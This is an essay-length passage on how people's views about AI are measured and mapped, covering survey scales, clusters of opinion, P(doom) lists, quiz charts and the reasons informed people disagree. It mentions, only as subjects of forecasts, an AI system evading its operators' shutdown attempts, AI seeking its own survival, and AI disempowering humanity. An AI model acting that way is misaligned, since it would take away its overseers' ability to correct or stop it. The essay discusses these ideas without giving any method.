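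Survey wording may partly explain why hope and fear about AI appear to be separate attitudes. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, so they agree both that AI is exciting and that it is dangerous. This makes hope and fear look less opposed than they are. A team led by Krägeloh (2025) encountered this problem when 604 American adults rated 96 statements. The team reversed the scores of the 54 negative statements and tried to build one scale by repeatedly removing the statements that fitted worst. The 14 that remained were all positive, which the team took as a sign that wording was affecting the answers. It ended up with separate eight-item scales for positive and negative attitudes, which it concluded were distinct. At an earlier stage, however, many statements had been related to both factors, and the team had considered a single scale the most workable interpretation.

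Other traits offer a partial check on the wording problem. In a second study, Schepman and Rodway found that people who trust others in general saw more benefits in AI, while agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of its drawbacks. If hope and fear were one attitude, the same traits should predict both. Some traits did, as people who distrust corporations were more negative on both scales and introverts were more positive on both. The evidence therefore favours two related attitudes over one, but it probably exaggerates how independent they are. Survey designers could measure this exaggeration by including some pessimistic statements about benefits, such as "AI will do little for medicine", and checking whether the answers correlated with hope or with answers to the other negative statements.

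### High hope and high fear together

A moderate correlation leaves room for many people who are both hopeful and afraid. If both scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who are above the median on both is:

share = 1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The same share of people are below the median on both.

| Correlation between hope and fear | Above the median on both |
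|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.9 | 7% |
| −0.5 | 17% |
| −0.4 | 18% |
| 0 | 25% |

Given the correlations in the British and Spanish studies, roughly one person in six is both more hopeful and more afraid than most people, and another one in six is less hopeful and less afraid. A single line from hope to fear would place both groups, about a third of the population, near its middle, as a quiz does when it averages people's answers.

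Surveys that ask about risks and benefits separately find people whose views don't fall along one line. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes an earlier study by Bao and colleagues, who sorted 2,700 American adults in 2020 into five groups by how they rated both. The second-largest group, with 28.5% of the sample, was "ambivalent", seeing large risks and large benefits. Another 6.6% were "indifferent". The largest group, a third of the sample, was negative, and no group was purely positive.

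Average answers in Schepman and Rodway's 2021 British sample were also mixed. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, agreement averaged 4.1 for the statement that AI is exciting and 3.3 for the statement that organisations use it unethically. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected mostly good outcomes but did not rule out an extremely bad one.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, collected hopes and fears as separate lists. They compared 330 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits but also called for regulation. The comparison is rough because the influential figures' views came from magazine interviews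 about their achievements, which would tend to bring out the benefits. Still, a view that combines many benefits with a call for regulation would be hard to place on one line.

### Do people form groups?

Studies that sort people by their views on AI can produce groups even if those views vary continuously along one scale. Similarly, a computer told to divide adults by height into three groups will produce short, medium and tall people, although height varies continuously. The studies need to show that their groups differ in more than their position on a scale, and that the data, rather than the researchers, determined how many groups there are.

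Rafe and colleagues used a survey by Pew Research Center from August 2024, with 5,255 American adults. Their title mentions profiles, but they used latent class analysis, since the answers were categories. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, false information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three asked about excitement, trust and regulation. To compare different numbers of groups, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for models that fit better but adds a penalty for complexity:

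BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + *p* × ln(*n*)

The BIC combines the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the answers, with *p*, the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n*, the number of people. A lower BIC is better. It was 100,067 with three groups, 98,939 with four, 98,252 with five and 97,584 with seven, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. On this measure alone, seven groups were better than four. They chose four because the gains became smaller after that, and because the smallest of five groups would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

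The table lists the researchers' groups from least to most worried. The last column shows each group's average answer to a question about whether AI or people drive better, from 1 (AI much better) to 4 (people much better). The researchers did not use this question to form the groups.

| Group | Share | Concern about the six harms | Trust AI with important decisions | AI or human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
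| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, and about half little or none | 38% trust it | 2.32 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Mostly "somewhat" | 46% distrust it | 2.64 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Mostly "very" | 68% distrust it | 2.47 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Mostly "extremely" | 79% distrust it | 2.42 |

Rafe and colleagues argue that these groups differ in kind rather than lying along one continuum. The columns on harms and trust suggest otherwise, because they rise together from one group to the next, much as they would if a single scale of worry were divided into four. Latent class analysis also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group, but this assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues attribute the failure to questions that shared answer options. Dividing a continuous scale into groups would also produce it, because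 people within each group would still differ in how worried they are.

The question about driving is better evidence for distinct groups, because the Moderate Skeptics were the least impressed by AI drivers, rather than the most alarmed group. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust of AI, but in their data the Moderate Skeptics were less likely to distrust AI than the two more worried groups. The differences are also small. The same four groups did appear when the researchers left out any one question, and they looked similar among Republicans and Democrats. This suggests that sorting people into four groups gives stable results, but it isn't evidence that four is the right number.

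People who argue about AI in public might divide more sharply than the general population. An exploratory project sorted about 740 Twitter accounts by their views. Its makers started from some 50 accounts they had picked by hand, added others by tracing who followed whom, and left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI model then summarised each account's views from its tweets, up to 1,000 per account, and grouped the summaries into five clusters:

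- people who think AI is dangerous but that good institutions and engineering can manage it
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default
- people who want to build general intelligence by scaling up today's methods
- people who want open models, so that a few companies don't hold all the power
- people who doubt that today's methods lead to general intelligence and care more about present harms.

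The first three clusters could share a line from doom to optimism. The other two would not fit on it, because the supporters of open models differ from the others mainly on who should control AI, and the doubters mainly on what AI can do. The makers published no measure of whether five clusters fit better than four or eight, and one of them described the work as too quick for firm conclusions. AI models are also trained on much commentary that already divides people into camps like these, so the model could have reproduced those camps instead of detecting them.

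Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that their views fell into just two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people can't control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they haven't come across the arguments, or they may never have looked for them because they weren't worried.

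Some studies start with groups and measure how far apart their views are. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners who research or build AI. The respondents, who were mostly European, were surveyed in 2025 and recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. Of the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the future effect, the public's figure was slightly lower, at 77%, and the practitioners' was slightly higher, at 51%.

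The gap between the public and practitioners depended on the topic. Only 4% of the public but 31% of practitioners thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Yet about half of each group strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will be conscious. Nearly half of the practitioners also agreed with most of the public about AI's present effects, so guessing someone's opinion from their job would often be wrong.

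Researchers who worry about AI worry about different things, which a single scale of worry can't show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and harms that people already suffer, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities. Both raised concerns about transparency, research that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. The two sets came from different conferences and laboratories, so the study assumed the divide from the start and can't show how many individual researchers care about both kinds of problem.

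### Why informed people disagree

Two people can stand far apart on a line because they disagree about the facts, what will happen, what causes what, or what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to separate these kinds of disagreement by analysing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Three AI models extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, even where the two guests had never met, for a total of 9,182 pairs.

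In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then searched for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether defensive AI systems could contain a dangerous one, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about present facts, although such facts made up 39% of the premises. Only 11% were about values.

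LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second attempt.

Arguments about extinction fit a single line better than other arguments about AI. On jobs, only 37% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, and on AI companionship only 26% did. An optimist might say that a chatbot eases loneliness and a pessimist that human company is better, and both could be right. A larger share of the disagreements about companionship were about values, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The arguments about extinction and companionship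 depend on different questions, so someone's place on a scale for extinction is uncertain evidence of where they stand on companionship.

Even on extinction, people reach the same conclusion for many different reasons. Koçak and colleagues catalogued 70 causal stories across the two sides. Twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, while ten argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Other optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals because people design it. New evidence that superintelligence was near would undermine the argument about timing but not the one about drives, so two optimists with the same score could react to it differently.

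These results depend heavily on AI models' judgements about what speakers meant and what type of claim they were making. Human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments, but the border between a forecast and a causal claim is often unclear. One host also chose the guests, and the arguments they gave on the podcast may not be what convinced them.

If people disagree because their forecasts differ, finding the right crux might reduce the disagreement. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. For example, if one person puts the risk of human extinction at 20% and another at 1%, a possible crux is whether, by 2030, an AI system will evade its operators' attempts to shut it down.

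| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction if it happens | 28% | 5.5% |
| Risk of extinction if it doesn't | 12% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 1% |

Whether the event happens would greatly affect both people's estimates. The sceptic's would be 5.5% if it happened, eleven times the 0.5% if it didn't. But if the sceptic came to agree that the event was 50% likely, their overall estimate would rise only to 0.5 × 5.5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 3%, and the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to 17. Most of the disagreement is about what each would conclude from the same event, and agreeing on another question about the near future might not change that either.

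The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same with real people in 2023. It brought together 22 participants for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work jointly to find out why they disagree. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants, who were experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Neither side's views changed much after weeks of reading and discussion. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes they identified would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

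Their estimates were much closer over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including extinction, a collapse in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried side 40%. The questions differ in more than their time limit, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, a good part of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could become so dangerous. The two sides would be at opposite ends of a chart of P(doom) by 2100, but close together if the chart used the longer, broader question.

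Koçak and colleagues cite adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that values play a small part. This is reasonable support, because people who talk for weeks have plenty of time to discover that they want different things. But both kinds of study drew on people willing to explain themselves at length to an opponent or an interviewer. Both probably included few people who would welcome machines replacing humanity or who reject AI on religious grounds.

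### When one line is enough

A single line summarizes people's views fairly well when all the questions concern the same kind of belief. Americans' worries about the six harms in Pew's survey come close to a single scale, because people who are very concerned about one tend to be very concerned about the others. A single line works less well for views of AI as a whole. Arees and colleagues note that the GAAIS's developers advise against adding its scores for hope and fear into one total, yet a quiz does this when it averages answers about benefits and dangers to place someone between "good" and "bad".

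Two scales are probably too few to describe the views of people who follow the debate closely. Supporters of open models differ from other optimists about who should hold power, and researchers in AI ethics differ from those in AI safety about which harms deserve attention first. Nobody knows how many scales would be enough, because the evidence for these divisions comes from sorting tweets and papers, not from putting the same questions to a large sample. None of the attitude scales includes questions about the probability of extinction, timelines and expected benefits together, so their results can't show whether those beliefs form one factor or three.

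The number of groups depends even more on the analyst. Rafe and colleagues could have defended five groups if they had accepted a very small one, or seven if they had followed the BIC alone. The groups would be more convincing if a second team, using different questions, found the same ones. So far, the groups' names match more closely than their members' views. Bao and colleagues' "ambivalent" Americans saw great risks as well as great benefits, while Rafe and colleagues gave the same name to the group that worried least.

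## What goes wrong when public figures are placed and labelled?

Doom or Bloom, a 2026 website, arranges portraits of more than 40 public figures between the labels "Doom" and "Bloom". A third label, "Civilizational change", seems to name a second direction on the chart. The list begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Marc Andreessen is 42nd. Between them are politicians such as Barack Obama and Bernie Sanders, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the heads of several AI companies. Visitors can fill in a questionnaire and compare their result with these figures' positions.

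The makers don't explain on the homepage how they determined the public figures' positions. The figures might have answered the questionnaire themselves, the makers might have judged them, or an AI model might have read their public statements. Obama, Sanders and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably didn't all take the questionnaire, so a person or a model probably inferred at least some of the positions. If so, comparing visitors with these figures is unreliable, because a visitor's position comes from answers to fixed questions, while Obama's may come from a few speeches that touched on hardly any of them.

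### Ed Zitron among the doomers

Zitron, who thinks AI is overhyped, is fourth in the list, between Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton. The order very probably follows positions on the chart, although the makers don't say so. The list isn't alphabetical, and it can't be ordered by fame, because Obama is only twentieth. The people at each end are also the ones most readers would expect there.

However, the order doesn't follow P(doom). Hinton and Elon Musk have both given 10–20%, yet Hinton is fifth and Musk 35th. Max Tegmark has given a figure above 90% but is 14th, behind Zitron, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru. Scott Alexander's estimate is higher than Hinton's, but Alexander is 23rd. Perhaps the scale reflects how much good and harm a person expects overall. Alexander could then be closer to Bloom than Hinton is because he expects more good from the futures that go well.

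Zitron expects harm. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) objects to environmental damage and to the finances of an industry he calls "sickly and frail". Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, calls Zitron the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Hinton, as Ma reports, fears a system capable enough to derive dangerous subgoals, so his worry depends on AI working very well.

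The same news about AI should push Zitron in the opposite direction from Hinton and Kokotajlo. If AI stopped improving, Hinton would have less to fear and Zitron would have more reason to expect a crash. If AI began doing whole jobs at a profit, Zitron's case would weaken and Kokotajlo's would grow stronger. A single line groups people who believe AI is dangerous because it works with people who believe it is harmful even though it doesn't work.

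The second direction, "Civilizational change", may separate Kokotajlo and Zitron again. If it measures how much AI will transform the world, they should be near opposite ends. But that helps only people who look at the whole chart, and most arguments about such charts are about who is close to the doomers. The other half of the list is similarly mixed. Arvind Narayanan, who expects gradual change, is 27th, between Sholto Douglas and Noam Brown, two researchers who have worked on some of the most advanced language models.

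Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a debate between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. A scale from Doom to Bloom has no natural place for someone who mainly cares about those harms, but anyone charting famous people has to put such critics somewhere.

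### Patron saints

The AI Compass assigns a "patron saint" to each of its 30 archetypes. In *Un test de 15 preguntas sobre cómo ves la IA actual*, Alvy (2026) lists Zitron as the saint of the Skeptic, Yudkowsky of Cassandra, Andreessen of the Optimist and, affectionately, Bender of the Luddites. The quiz's hype axis separates Zitron from Yudkowsky. A Boing Boing writer who took the quiz landed near Zitron and found the result predictable.

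A familiar name makes an archetype easy to grasp, but the match may be poor. "The B2B SaaS Consultant" thinks AI will raise productivity by a single-digit percentage, and its saint is the journalist Matt Yglesias. One Hacker News user thought Yglesias expected considerably more and suggested another journalist. The saint of "The True Believer", according to disassociated, is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. Two bloggers doubted that this label fitted them, and it may fit Askell no better.

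Users also treat a saint's place on the map as a measurement of that person's views. One user, writing in Imperfect, was matched with the investor Paul Graham and concluded from the map that they apparently saw AI as slightly better and more transformative than Graham did. That would follow only if Graham had answered the same questions. Willison's answers matched the archetype named after him, and asking the other 29 saints to take the quiz would check their archetypes too.

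### Percentages that nobody quite gave

Lists of famous people's P(doom) look more exact than a chart because each entry is a number. One widely copied online list covers 39 people, and its footnotes show where some of the numbers came from.

| Person | Entry | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Above 0% | The risk is "big enough to take seriously" |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% | It is as likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner |
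| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | It is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | He has little sympathy for people who are confident either way |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 5–50%, dated May 2025 | He gave the estimate in an interview in May 2011 |

Legg's entry is dated to when somebody last consulted the interview, 14 years after he gave it. He made his estimate before modern language models existed, but a reader would assume he made it after ChatGPT. Karnofsky was commenting on overconfidence when he said that, in an imagined case where very powerful AI arrives soon, he didn't sympathize with anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Booch and LeCun were making vivid comparisons, and Altman's entry would be true of nearly everyone on the list.

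Even careful estimates in the same column can differ in the outcome, time period or assumptions they cover. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave 50% on the assumption that someone creates superintelligence, while Evan Hubinger gave "more than 10%" for the next decade only, without that assumption. Paul Christiano's 50% is rounded up from his 46% estimate for irreversible damage to humanity's future, and his estimate for most people dying is much lower.

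Lists also leave out people who reject the question. Someone who built a search tool for 392 podcast episodes on AI safety used it to compare P(doom) figures. They described the philosopher William MacAskill's 10–20% as among the lowest "in serious circles", though the list of 39 gives him 1–10%. Commenters replied that people with low estimates seldom appear on such podcasts, and the tool's maker agreed, naming LeCun as an example.

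Globaia's chart of estimates avoids several of these errors. Globaia plotted only numbers that people had stated themselves and removed any it couldn't trace. People who have spoken about the risk without giving a number appear in a separate band, with their words. The shape of each marker shows whether the person was estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone, that it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, that people will lose control of it, or that things will go very badly. All four kinds of estimate still share one axis, so readers have to remember not to compare markers of different shapes.

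### Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange because news articles were repeating "not inconceivable" without the rest. Readers could easily think Hinton had given an ominous estimate when he had declined to give one.

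Later that year Hinton left Google and put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In June 2024 he gave his independent view of over 50% and his adjusted figure of 10–20% in the same answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying the risk is "more than 50 percent", but the quotation ends before the adjustment. Someone who read that page and then saw "10–20%" in a list might think he had become much less worried.

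The Guardian soon added a time frame to the lower figure, summarizing its report *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* as a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% seemed a reasonable enough estimate and 1% would be silly, but that nobody really knew how to estimate it. He also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

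His percentage has thus hardly changed since 2023, but the danger he describes is now much closer. The interviewer had asked him about a forecast for the next decade. If his 10% also covered ten years, it equals about 1.05% a year, assuming a constant annual risk. Over 30 years, it would be about 0.35% a year. A list that printed only "10%" would hide this threefold increase in annual risk. In October, however, 凤凰网 reported his estimate as 10–20% over the coming decades, so part of the apparent change may depend on which period a journalist recorded.

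Reports also attribute forecasts to the wrong person. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) credited Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, with the forecast that Hinton was asked about. The forecast was Hubinger's, as the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) shows.

By then Hinton's number was drawing criticism. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of doom "hurtful". Huang also complained that Hinton's figure wasn't based on science or research. Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also covered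 his reply.

Huang is right about where the number comes from, and Hinton himself has called it a guess. But the car comparison works only if the risk is near 10%, because people willingly get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance of rolling over. Hinton is therefore making a rough claim about the size of the risk, even if he doesn't mean it as a forecast. Huang's objection shows that this claim is uncertain, but gives no reason to think the risk is small.

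### Labels as identities

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has complained that arguments about AI on Twitter are mostly about which tribe a person belongs to, such as doomers, accelerationists, techno-optimists or effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much AI safety research). He worries that labels let people decide whether to agree with someone before they hear what that person thinks. He thought the arguments would go far better with concrete claims and probabilities, and made a chart to encourage them.

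Anyone who knew Scott Alexander only as a co-author of *AI 2027* would probably guess that he expects advanced AI sooner than he does. After a quarrel with somebody who had misread him, he set out his beliefs in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

People can also choose beliefs to fit a label they want. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) admits that he is strongly drawn to views according to "the type of guy" they would make him. He compares this to filling a plate at a buffet with some effective altruism, some of the economist Tyler Cowen's ideas about capitalism, and some everyday techno-optimism. He is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better, and he is drawn to the view that AI won't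 endanger humanity but will make the world wonderfully strange. When he walks past an ordinary bookshop in Washington, arguments about AI risk feel shallow to him.

Masley doesn't think relying on his tastes is an adult way to think about the next ten years, because they would have led him to play down both world wars before they began. He resisted them once, as a teacher in early 2020, when he told his class to take their belongings home every day, about a week and a half before COVID closed the school. Most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea. Yet he had gone to work on the day of an anonymous shooting threat, because such threats are nearly always false, and he had tried to talk students out of believing that climate change would wipe out society within a few years. Someone who labelled him a "doomer" or an "optimist" would not have predicted all three decisions, because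 he based each one on the evidence about that particular danger.

Masley's essay is candid, but it describes only one person and can't show how common the habit is. He also felt drawn to it without any quiz assigning him an archetype, so abolishing labels wouldn't end it. American opinion offers some support for his worry. Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on extinction since 2023, although both groups watched the same technology improve. But they may have different reasons to trust the government and the companies, in which case part of the gap is a disagreement about facts.

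There is also evidence that people with different labels sometimes share views. Soares and the founder of effective accelerationism signed the same statement against Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Hinton groups Musk with Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel as men who see themselves as "supermen" entitled to run society. Musk's P(doom) is the same as Hinton's, while Andreessen's is zero, so Hinton was grouping them by their attitude to power.

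### Newcomers and politics

The case for labels is that nobody can begin by reading everything 40 public figures have written. A week after Coxon's resignation, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) introduced readers to the leading names under two labels. Alvy thinks the AI Compass's archetypes give quite a good picture of the debate, though they may not be an exact taxonomy, and likes that nobody comes out as simply for or against AI.

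A label helps a newcomer only if it leads to correct guesses. A newcomer who assumes that people close to "Doom" on Doom or Bloom expect extremely powerful AI would be wrong about Zitron, Bender and Gebru, three of the first eight names. The AI Compass would prevent this mistake, but few people will remember its 30 archetypes.

In politics, people who agree can use a shared name to find one another and to let others know roughly what they want. Supporters of effective accelerationism chose their own name, but opponents find labels just as useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed consumers' negative feelings about AI on "the Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026), an X account linked to the US Department of War posted in September that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist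 country". Neither slogan contains a claim about AI that anyone could check, and both encourage people to dismiss a warning because of who gave it.

In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, both critics of the industry, coined the label "TESCREAL". It is an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies that they trace to a common tradition, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The term may be useful for intellectual history, but it is a poor guide to what people want done about AI. Mathur names both Yudkowsky and Altman as prominent voices in these circles, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work that Altman's company does.

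No study seems to have tested whether labels help newcomers more than they mislead them. Researchers could give one group of newcomers a label for each public figure and another group two sentences on what each figure claims, then ask both groups to predict the figures' answers to new questions. Hinton and Zitron would be good figures to include.

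## What can be used instead of a single map?

People who want to express more than a dot on a map or a label can fill in a profile of separate answers, work through branching questions, or give a few carefully defined estimates. All three take more effort than a single scale, and each records different information. Joan, an invented respondent, serves as an example for all three.

Joan thinks there is a 45% chance that AI stalls this century before it outdoes the best human scientists. If it doesn't, she sees a 60% chance that AI remains a tool in a civilization people today would recognize, and a 70% chance that such a future is mostly good. If AI remakes civilization completely, she thinks it is 70% likely to destroy humanity and 30% likely to look after people well.

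| Outcome | Calculation | Joan's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | | 45% |
| AI remains a tool, mostly for good | 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 23.1% |
| AI remains a tool, mostly for ill | 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 9.9% |
| AI remakes civilization and looks after people | 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 6.6% |
| AI remakes civilization and destroys humanity | 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 15.4% |

Suppose a line from doom to optimism scores a good outcome as +1, a bad one as −1 and a stall as 0. Joan's average is 0.231 + 0.066 − 0.099 − 0.154 = +0.04, almost at the midpoint. Someone certain that AI will stall would score 0, nearly the same as Joan, although she thinks there is a 15% chance that AI destroys humanity.

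### Profiles of separate answers

The chart that Rob Bensinger made in 2023 to get people away from tribal labels, AI Views Snapshots, has 12 questions and no total score. Its central term is "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Wood (2023), in *Transcendent questions on the future of AI*, welcomes a term like this because discussions that mention AGI tend to collapse into arguments about what AGI is. The questions cover:

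- whether STEM+ AI is physically impossible, and whether it will exist by 2035 and by 2100
- whether, if someone builds it, AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years, whether they will do so within ten years, and whether they will do so within three months
- whether a universe that AI colonizes after wiping out humanity would be at least about as good as one in which humanity survived
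- whether people could in principle build vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good, and whether researchers will solve enough of alignment to prevent a world-endangering AI
- whether technical research does more than policy work to prevent catastrophes, and whether governments will handle the risk reasonably
- whether never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy.

For each question, people choose a band: below 1%, around 10%, around 50%, around 90% or above 99%. They can also mark the bands that a well-informed, reasonable person might choose. A respondent can therefore record that they think something is unlikely but wouldn't call someone foolish for expecting it, which an ordinary quiz doesn't allow.

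Wood particularly likes the separation of what AIs will be able to do from what they will do. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, expected AIs to become able to disempower humanity but not to do it. Tang also thought that STEM+ AI would almost certainly exist by 2035 and almost certainly not exist by 2100. When a reader asked whether this was a contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much, partly with AI's help, that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. A single line would have shown Tang as an optimist and left out this unusual forecast.

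Some questions still combine several beliefs. A person could think that disempowerment within three months is very unlikely either because AI will improve slowly or because it will be friendly. One respondent asked whether a well-meaning AI that took over and created a decent utopia would count as disempowering humanity. Joan's answer depends on whether it would. If STEM+ AI exists, she gives a 28% chance that AI destroys humanity, but a 40% chance that it takes charge in one way or another. She also has to choose between "around 10%" and "around 50%", neither of which describes 28% well.

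The question about a universe without humans is harder still. One respondent imagined an AI future with a 1% chance of being great and a human future with a 40% chance, both otherwise mediocre, and couldn't tell whether to answer 1% or 60%. The AI future has only a 1% chance of being great, but roughly a 60% chance of being no worse than the human one, because the human future has a 60% chance of being mediocre.

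Comparing two people's snapshots means comparing 12 pairs of answers, and one user built a spreadsheet to do this. A survey launched as a pilot in 2026 is easier to read. It takes five to ten minutes and, like political quizzes such as 8values, places people on several scales. There are six, including one on whether artificial systems could ever be conscious. Its makers chose topics on which experts disagree, but this doesn't show that six is the right number of scales.

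### Branching questions

A tree divides outcomes one question at a time, and each answer determines what comes next. The simplest example is *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. Its first question is whether AI will fizzle. If so, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI matters but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. If not, the second question is whether civilization will recognizably continue, and the third is whether the outcome will be good or bad.

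If civilization continues, the good outcome is "Futurama", in which AI remains a tool and does about as much for people as earlier technological revolutions. The bad one is "AI-Dystopia", where similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite. If civilization doesn't continue, AIs either act like benevolent gods toward people ("Singularia") or cause human extinction through hostility or indifference ("Paperclipalypse").

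Joan thinks there is a 45% chance that AI will stall, so she answers that it won't fizzle. She then answers that civilization will continue and that the outcome will be good, which takes her to Futurama. She chose the answer she thought more likely at every step, yet she gives Futurama only a 23% chance, about half of what she gives AI-Fizzle, which she ruled out at the first question. Her result also leaves out the 15% chance she gives extinction. If she raised her probability of a stall to 55%, her result would change to AI-Fizzle.

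The wrong label could affect policy. Aaronson and Barak think regulation in Futurama should mainly stop the world from becoming AI-Dystopia, for instance by preventing a few companies from holding too much power. They think anything short of draconian rules might be futile in Paperclipalypse. A government that knew only Joan's label would not know that she also gives Paperclipalypse a substantial probability.

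However, a tree separates "AI stalls" from "AI goes well". Someone who thinks AI is about to stall and someone who expects it to end poverty might both put P(doom) below 1%, so a line based on that number would place them together. *Five Worlds of AI* separates them at the first question. It also shows why some critics of AI talk past each other. A reader of the post observed that one camp worries about getting AI-Dystopia instead of Futurama, and the other about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia. The two camps have to discuss whether civilization will recognizably continue before they can agree on what to prevent.

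The *Singularity Possibilities Map* has 28 endings in 13 families. Four endings are versions of "The Plateau", such as "The Capable Tool" and "The Near Miss", and three are versions of "The Flourishing". Users answer about 20 of roughly 50 questions on AI's capabilities, alignment, governance and power. The site then generates a timeline of the resulting future and scenes showing how its events would affect someone in the user's profession. All this takes about five minutes, according to evanevan's *A choose-your-own-adventure through 28 possible AI futures*.

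A tree with more questions can distinguish more futures, but it also leaves out more of the user's doubt about each answer. If a user is 80% sure of each of 20 answers, and the answers are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The ending can be more likely than that, because several paths may lead to it. But a detailed story about the user's own job can easily make a path seem more probable than the user's answers imply.

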